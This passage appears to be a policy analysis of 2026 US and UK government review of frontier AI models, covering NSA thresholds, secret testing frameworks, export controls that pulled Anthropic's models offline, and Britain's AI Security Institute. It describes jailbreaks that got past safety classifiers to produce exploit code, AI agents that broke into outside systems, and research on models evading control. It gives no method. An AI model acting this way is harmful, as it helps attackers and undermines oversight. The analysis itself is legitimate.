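The biggest change was that the NSA now had clear authority to set the threshold for a dangerous model, at least for hacking, the danger that most worried officials. The order did not cover biological or chemical weapons, or models that act harmfully on their own, so the Center kept its earlier assignments on those subjects.

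A model that crosses the NSA's threshold is reviewed but not blocked, which probably pushes the threshold down. In the earlier threshold formula, B / (B + M), B is now the harm from a needless review rather than a needless block. A needless block might lose a company months of sales, while a needless review would set it back a few weeks at most and take some NSA staff time. If officials rate the harm from a needless review at 1 and from a missed danger at 99, they should review any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. The order bases its threshold on capability rather than probability, but the same reasoning would lead the NSA to cover many models.

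The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the arrangement could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order also came with no new money. The program is meant to improve cybersecurity, but collecting sensitive details of every leading model in federal computer systems would create an attractive target for thieves.

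### NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which focuses on using AI rather than restraining it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable and operate within the law.

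NSPM-11 also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI technology. This help could include joint testing and research. The NSA is to provide its share through its AI Security Center, which Biden had put in charge of classified cyber tests.

Together, the two documents gave the NSA several reasons to want early access to a model. Its staff could check whether the model was dangerous, help protect it from theft, and find out whether their colleagues could use it. Those purposes may conflict, because a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into networks is both a danger to the public and a useful tool for an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model it receives, but leaves the agencies and companies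 to work them out.

### The Center goes quiet

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the Center. Officials had told it to stop publishing its test findings and, according to Gold's sources, to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. The ban on meetings must have made it hard for the Center to chair the interagency TRAINS task force, as it was supposed to do.

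Senator Budd objected in a letter dated June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wanted the Center to work with the NSA, whose expertise he called critical, rather than take the work away from it. He also wanted the Center's research published as far as possible. His best example was its work on DeepSeek, in which the Center had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House and copied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was formally responsible for the Center.

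There are decent reasons to keep some test results secret. From a report that a new model can break into a particular kind of system, criminals could learn which model to steal and what to attack with it. But the halt went well beyond the order, which classified only the benchmarking of cyber capabilities. Anyone could already download and test DeepSeek's models, so withholding information about their flaws mainly kept it from American customers rather than adversaries.

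The Center's leadership was also unstable. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns as director, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found that nobody had given a reason. Christiano had also left by late August. The head of NIST became acting director, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking why there was no permanent director. The office still had only about 30 people.

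### A framework nobody could read

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also secret (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it in September.

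Large companies had read the review framework, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. Seeing the rules helps a developer plan a release, prepare for the tests, and work out whether a model is covered. Even at the larger companies, according to Gold's sources, people were confused about which types of models the government would review.

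The administration's strongest reason for secrecy is that companies design around published limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. A developer who knew exactly which hacking tests counted could train a model to score just below the threshold. That justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not which agency receives a model, how long the review lasts, or what legal authority the government is using.

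At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director told an audience that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary program, but that the deputy director did not say which companies had joined. Wanting such broad access is natural for an intelligence agency, and it also follows from the calculation above, since a review that takes the reviewer little effort is worth doing even when danger is unlikely.

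### Sixty withheld pages

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued about three and a half weeks later (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

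The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the first twenty, which officials had blacked out almost completely. Marcus could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told him that criteria known only to a few powerful officials and companies invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

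In September the group narrowed its request to four things:

- the framework itself;
- the terms on which companies could join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, apparently the one that the June order told Treasury to set up for finding and fixing software flaws;
- the identity of the "trusted partners";
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On October 30 Cairncross's office replied that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

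For those seven pages, the government cited three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal communications. The last exemption seems a poor fit for finished rules that outside companies have read, and a judge may eventually have to decide. So far the lawsuit has revealed only the document's title, date and page count. A similar lawsuit in the 1990s uncovered minutes that showed how much influence the NSA had over NIST's signature standard.

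### A task force under the intelligence director

In late September, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force and coordinate the government's work on AI. By October 12 the Center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), matching Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

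The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, none from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Cairncross's proposal in May would have put testing under the intelligence director. The October decision gave the director coordination instead of testing, and the Center stayed in Commerce, at least formally. Clayton is an unusual intelligence chief because he is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civilian regulator that relies on public disclosure. If he comes to defend the NSA's secrecy, that will be decent evidence for Miles's law.

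A week later, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information, the administration was planning to move three senior Center officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer. Both accounts could be true, though each favors the side of the official who gave it.

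In November two former officials said that the White House had asked Center staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the Center more attention and money. The Center could use the money, since its allocation is $10 million a year. But an informal reporting line is a poor way to get either benefit. It gives the White House influence over the Center's findings without making anyone there publicly answerable for them, and the next chief of staff could easily end it.

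### December: the NSA's secret reviews

The newest account suggests the NSA has been doing far more than the June order describes. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

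He does not identify the models or say who made each decision, and some of them may be the ones that became public in June. If other companies have also held back models at the NSA's request, the order is less voluntary than its wording suggests. A company can legally refuse, but it knows that the government has forced models off the market before.

His account is most detailed on encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind it. The companies had not broken widely used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused.

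The NSA then issued a public warning and told organizations how to move to newer encryption methods. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

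An agency that cared only about interception would have had a reason to keep quiet, because it relies on weaknesses in other people's encryption. Here the NSA seems to have put its protective mission first, perhaps because the companies already knew about the problem and China might soon learn of it. By then the NSA had published a warning with instructions, while the Center had published nothing for months, contrary to the expectation that security agencies publish less.

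### Is the Center still the main tester?

News reports in autumn 2026 still described the Center as the office that tests new models. ABC News called it the division "charged with assessing the safety" of new AI products, and Reuters wrote that it evaluates advanced models and plays a role in the framework. These descriptions can be accurate even though the NSA controls the threshold, because testing a model and deciding what the result means are separate powers.

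If a company gave the government a new model, the Center's staff might spend weeks testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, or hacks well on unclassified exercises. The NSA might run a shorter set of classified hacking tests. Although the Center would have done most of the testing, it could not make the model a covered frontier model by finding it dangerously good at hacking. The NSA's director could designate the model without asking the Center, or decline to designate it even if the Center urged it.

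The Center had lost its voice and much of its standing inside the government, but it kept a good part of its access. Its agreements with five companies seem to have stayed in place, and at least three of those companies still talked to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the Center and the NSA about their progress on encryption.

### The best case for each side

The argument for the NSA starts with the secrecy of the most useful hacking tests. To find out whether a model can get into a well-defended military network, testers need to know how the network is defended, and their results amount to a list of its weaknesses. The NSA has the people, computers and secure buildings to run such tests. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The encryption findings support his claim about handling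 a crisis, since an office of about 30 people could hardly have judged them alone.

Some of Gold's sources told her almost the opposite. They said that the Center was the only agency properly staffed for testing, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. They were probably thinking of the job of getting accurate measurements from a language model that may recognize it is being tested, which requires different expertise from breaking ciphers.

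Commerce officials also argued that companies would stop cooperating with an intelligence agency and that foreign governments would see its safety tests as a weapon. So far, the evidence is against the first prediction, as at least three companies brought the NSA some of their most sensitive results. The second is harder to check, but the international rejection of two NSA ciphers in 2018 gives it some support.

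Uren makes a better argument for keeping a civilian tester. AI companies also worry that their models could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and the NSA has no special expertise in that. He thinks the intelligence agencies should contribute what they know but not run the whole assessment.

The aides who opposed any order warned that pre-release review would slow American companies, and supporters replied that it would be voluntary and brief. If officials have since rejected several models in secret, the opponents predicted the program's direction more accurately, whether or not the rejections were justified.

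The case for having the NSA test models on hacking and codebreaking is strong. But it doesn't justify the separate decisions to let the NSA set the threshold without consulting NIST and to have the Center stop publishing on subjects the NSA does not study.

### Agencies, factions or the president?

The positions officials took in May fit their agencies' missions. Commerce defended a voluntary program that companies liked, and security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine dangerous models. Mythos was a real change in the threat and alarmed nearly everyone, which explains why the argument began when it did. But it can't explain who got which power, since both sides were reacting to the same model.

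Yet the White House itself made many of the decisive moves. It removed Burns, took down the May announcement, kept the Center out of meetings and moved its senior staff. Cairncross proposed the intelligence center, and he and Kratsios ended up supervising the Center's officials. Treasury's place at the head of the June order is also hard to explain by its mission. The department has a stake in protecting banks from hackers but no obvious expertise in testing AI models. The standing of its secretary, Scott Bessent, is a likelier explanation, especially as his department later directed the November rule on AI chips.

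If Lutnick did invite two White House officials to jointly manage his testing office with him, that is also hard to explain simply as an agency protecting its own authority. He may have been trying to keep the Center in Commerce by sharing control of it, or he may have cared less about it than his staff did.

Krasner would point out that Trump canceled one order, signed another and chose Clayton. Trump's stated worry that rules would slow American companies explains the delay and probably the disclaimer about licensing, but not why the Center lost its mandate between the draft and the final order. A mandate for a civilian office that cannot compel anyone would have burdened companies no more than a threshold set by the NSA. Most likely, Trump decided how heavy the rules could look, and his aides and the agencies settled among themselves who would run them.

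The index of withheld records lists a draft of the order that could test this. It is dated May 24, three days after Trump canceled the signing and nine days before he signed the final version. If the draft already gave the NSA authority over the threshold, the agencies and aides had probably agreed on that before Trump canceled. If it didn't, someone added the provision in the nine days before he signed.

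## Export controls on Anthropic's models and the delay of GPT-5.6, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that night. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Mythos 5 had only ever been open to vetted organizations, and the government let some of them have it back from June 26. That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at the government's request. The June order had left companies to decide whether to release a model, but within a month the government was making that decision in at least two cases.

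### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organizations could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests if they look like hacking.

A "jailbreak" is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found one that worked on Fable 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.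 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The jailbreak may have been minor. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many of them found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic wanted its product back, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but Lutnick's letter gave no details.

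### A rule about foreigners

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

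Under the "deemed export" rule in American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company cut off everyone. Export rules had also weakened encryption products sold in the United States in the 1990s, but that was because a separate American version cost too much, whereas Anthropic had no time to make one.

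Commerce may have intended to remove the models entirely. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing an unnamed US official, describes a second phone call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is right, Commerce used its power over exports to recall a product at home. This worked only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were Americans. A developer that verified its users' identities could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans.

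The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter restricted citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

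Commerce could reply that a foreign company might question a model millions of times and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. But the export rules' definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that slow extraction does not count as a release, distillation probably doesn't either.

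A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may allow the judge to avoid ruling on the challenge, much as the appeals court did in the Bernstein encryption case.

Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that State, Defense and Energy review license applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter.

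Commerce could therefore impose the requirement without going through the 90-day series of committees in which other departments can outvote it. This route is attractive to an agency that wants to act quickly, or to a president who wants it to.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. The company then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the extra caution that officials had demanded made programmers' work harder.

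On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

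Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, computing power for tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It offered the early access to "designated government partners" but did not say whether these would be the Center, the NSA or someone else.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

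- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attack then needs;
- how easily others could find the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, and in June there was no agreed scale.

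### Who decided?

Most accounts of the decision come from anonymous sources. The main exceptions are Lutnick's letters, Kessler's testimony, Anthropic's statements and public posts by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Quartz (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Trump personally authorized the restriction and put Lutnick in charge. Transformer described a "war of influence" among people close to the president.

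| Person or agency | Reported role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Authorized the restriction | Press reports; an unnamed official told Axios the same |
| Lutnick, Commerce | Signed the letters and led the response | The letters |
| Kessler, BIS | Took part in discussions and defended the order | Press reports; his own testimony |
| Bessent, Treasury | Took Jassy's call; later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic | Unnamed sources and press reports |
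| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Pressed Commerce alongside Bessent | Transformer |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Joined calls and technical talks with Anthropic | Press reports |
| NSA | Urged emergency controls before Fable 5 came out; rejected Anthropic's first fixes | Press reports; an unnamed official |
| The Center | Tested the model; rejected the first fixes with the NSA | Kessler and Anthropic on testing; an unnamed official on the fixes |
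| Sacks, outside adviser | Defended the order in public | His own posts |

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named the Center as the office that makes such assessments. His account carries some weight because he gave it on the record, but he also had good reason to make a hurried decision sound methodical.

The Center had apparently tested the model days before the order, and its director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer concluded that the Center's evaluations had little influence on what happened. Anthropic says that the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so of the old safeguards before June 12, the government's own testers had given Lutnick little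 reason to act.

The report that the Center joined the NSA in rejecting the first fixes does not necessarily contradict this, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail to stop one trick. The Center could not easily clear up the matter, since the White House had told it to stop publishing. The Center seems to have had more influence over how the models returned than over whether they became unavailable.

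### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, citing The Information, says the request for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, Cairncross's office and the science office. Lutnick then phoned Altman, although OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials.

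OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to around 20 partners. Altman had told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer, but OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such an arrangement the "long-term default". It argued that government control of access keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including developers and businesses.

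On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department when Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude domestic mass surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons.

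When they could not agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never before applied to an American business. The designation barred the military from using the models and defense contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

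The release of Mythos in April improved relations, because security officials and banks wanted to know what the model could do. Bessent and Wiles met Amodei that month while the lawsuit continued. By June, one part of the government treated Anthropic's models as too risky for the military to use, and another as too powerful for foreigners to use.

### Alarm

Officials were worried about Mythos well before Amazon's report. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get access to the model, and the administration approved it. The company later added about 50 more. According to *Washington Post* reporting summarized by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company quickly removed a telecommunications company when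 the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

This history explains why the June 12 order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Amazon had found a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted users, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5. Concern about which foreigners had access to Mythos 5 is a much better reason, and it also fits an order based on nationality.

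Alarm about the jailbreak itself is a less convincing explanation for the recall of Fable 5, because Commerce left other models on the market that could produce the same exploit. Officials may not have known about those models' capability on June 11, because Jassy's warning went to White House officials and then to the Treasury, and neither tests models.

### Agency rivalry

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a growing clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the two men were working closely together. Lutnick, who had reportedly lost favor earlier, regained it through the crisis.

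Rivalry probably explains why so many offices joined the talks and why OpenAI heard from several of them, but it explains much less about the order. No agency is known to have opposed the order, and the Commerce Department signed it even though its mission is to promote American business. Under a simple version of Miles's law, Commerce would have opposed it. The NSA's position fits its mission well, and Bessent's initial alarm fits Treasury's, given the danger to banks. But if Trump authorized the order himself, Commerce's mission may have mattered less than the fact that it had the only quick legal tool.

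### Hostility toward Anthropic

There is plenty of evidence, mostly from anonymous sources, of hostility toward Anthropic, which is an odd basis for a national security restriction. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now regretted it. Others objected that the company had dismissed Amazon's report and enlisted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat". One source suggested that a change of attitude might solve the problem and leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

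Sacks, who had publicly accused Anthropic of fearmongering the previous October, gave a different account under his own name. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. An unnamed White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

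OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. It had signed its own Pentagon contract for classified work around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June. OpenAI's treatment is therefore the best available test of whether hostility alone explains the government's actions. If it did, OpenAI should have been free to release GPT-5.6 as it liked.

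| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after public release | Before release |
| How | An order backed by criminal penalties | A request |
| Time to respond | 90 minutes | About a month of previews |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | Around 20 partners |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 12 days, until the go-ahead |

The comparison supports the view that the government restricted powerful models in general out of real concern about their cyber capabilities. Hostility may also have affected how roughly it treated Anthropic. OpenAI's longer cooperation could explain some of the difference, as could the fact that hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable 5.

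The order of events weakens the test, however. Allowing an unrestricted release of GPT-5.6 after June 12 would have seemed to confirm that officials were punishing Anthropic, so they had a political reason to restrict OpenAI as well. OpenAI also had a reason not to object, because it had just seen what could happen to a company that argued.

Alarm therefore looks like the main cause of the restrictions, and distrust of Anthropic seems to have made the first one harsher. Two cases are too few to measure how much harsher. A release by a third company with equally capable models and no history with either side would be more informative.

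### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events together created a licensing system, though no single step did. He says the government now sets the standard models must meet, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them, all without a law from Congress. In his view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request having seen Anthropic punished.

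The rules were still secret in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No public document showed which models the system covered, who had seen the rules, or whether joining would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

This criticism also comes from outside Conner's side of politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of OpenAI's limited release that the June order had in fact established compulsory preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to the method. It grants that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but argues that this system had no agreed threshold or formal test and acted only after the product was on sale.

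The administration maintains that the program is voluntary, in keeping with the June order's disclaimer. A White House official told CNBC in July that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report, citing two unnamed people, said the administration had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary.

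The position is formally accurate, since no statute or published regulation requires a developer to submit a model, and OpenAI's timing broke no law. But Kessler weakened the claim considerably when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies had learned from the episode that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its developer ignores the process in the June order. The program is hardly voluntary, because Kessler runs export controls and mentioned them as the consequence of staying out.

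Developers are in one respect worse off than they would be under an ordinary license. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5 before June 9. If so, someone in the government approved the release and someone else rejected it a few days later. A formal license would at least have settled whose approval counted, and the company could have asked for reasons and appealed. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

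The government's leverage also depends on the legal theory that using a model online counts as an export, which no court is known to have approved. If a judge rejected that theory, BIS would lose its quickest way to stop a release, and companies could more easily refuse the government's next request.

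## Britain's AI Security Institute and its intelligence agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian government research office of about 200 people, also examined Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Anthropic released them in June 2026. The institute works closely with GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and is the British counterpart of the NSA. It also works with GCHQ's public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and public bodies on defending their networks. Unlike their American counterparts, these bodies are not known to have fought over testing.

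### Who does what

In 2023 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of the taskforce that preceded the institute, according to BusinessCloud. The government set up the institute that November as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants, and the science department employed them until July 2026. Two people of equal rank run the institute. The chief research officer leads on science, and the director leads on policy, operations and national security, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's job advertisement from June 2026. The director therefore deals most with the intelligence agencies but does not direct the research.

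In a February 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the science and technology secretary, described the institute's main partnerships:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, helps assess whether models could assist with science that has both civilian and military uses.
- The NCSC contributes its expertise in cybersecurity.
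- The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, works with a new institute team on criminal misuse.

The institute and several of these partners also belong to the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Security Matters reported that the laboratory would start with £8.22 million of government money and include GCHQ and several universities.

Kyle described the institute as keeping responsibility for each subject while drawing on other agencies' expertise. Biden's 2024 memorandum instead assigned classified testing of AI models for hacking risks to the NSA and testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

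It is much less clear who sees classified results. Neither Kyle's letter nor the job advertisement covers this. The director's post required "security check" clearance, which normally allows regular access to secret documents but only occasional, supervised access to top secret ones. GCHQ's own staff need a higher clearance. An individual director may well hold it too, but the requirement suggests that GCHQ could keep its most sensitive findings to itself, as the NSA could under Biden's memorandum.

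The institute publishes much of its unclassified work, including Inspect, its free software for running tests, which American testers also use. In a recent study described on its website, the institute compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of the best closed models. The downloadable models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A bank or hospital could use that estimate to judge how soon criminals will have today's best tools.

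### From Safety to Security

On February 14, 2025, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", according to *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

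He was mostly right about the research. The criminal misuse team was new, and Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. But he told the committee that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias. He also wrote that the government could not ignore dangers from the models themselves, rather than from people misusing them. Howard Lutnick's list of tasks for the Center, issued less than four months later, also dropped discrimination and free expression, but it left out models acting on their own too. The British institute still studies whether models can evade human control. By June 2026 it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

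In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. Transformer broke the news that October in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* and expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step toward defense and away from safety.

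The institute kept publishing under Beaumont, including detailed results on how well named American models could hack, which suggests that he did not bring GCHQ's habits with him. This fits Miles's law, because his new job depended on the trust of companies and outside researchers. The evidence is weak, though, since he stayed less than a year and other people led the science. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that he was returning to GCHQ. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up the institute.

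### What the institute found in American models

In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on a range of forbidden requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the method got the model to produce prohibited material for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

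The institute separately measured how well GPT-5.5 could attack simulated networks. The model was among the strongest tested but, like every earlier model, failed to break through a simulated industrial control system. The institute cautioned that a real attack would probably be harder, because its simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

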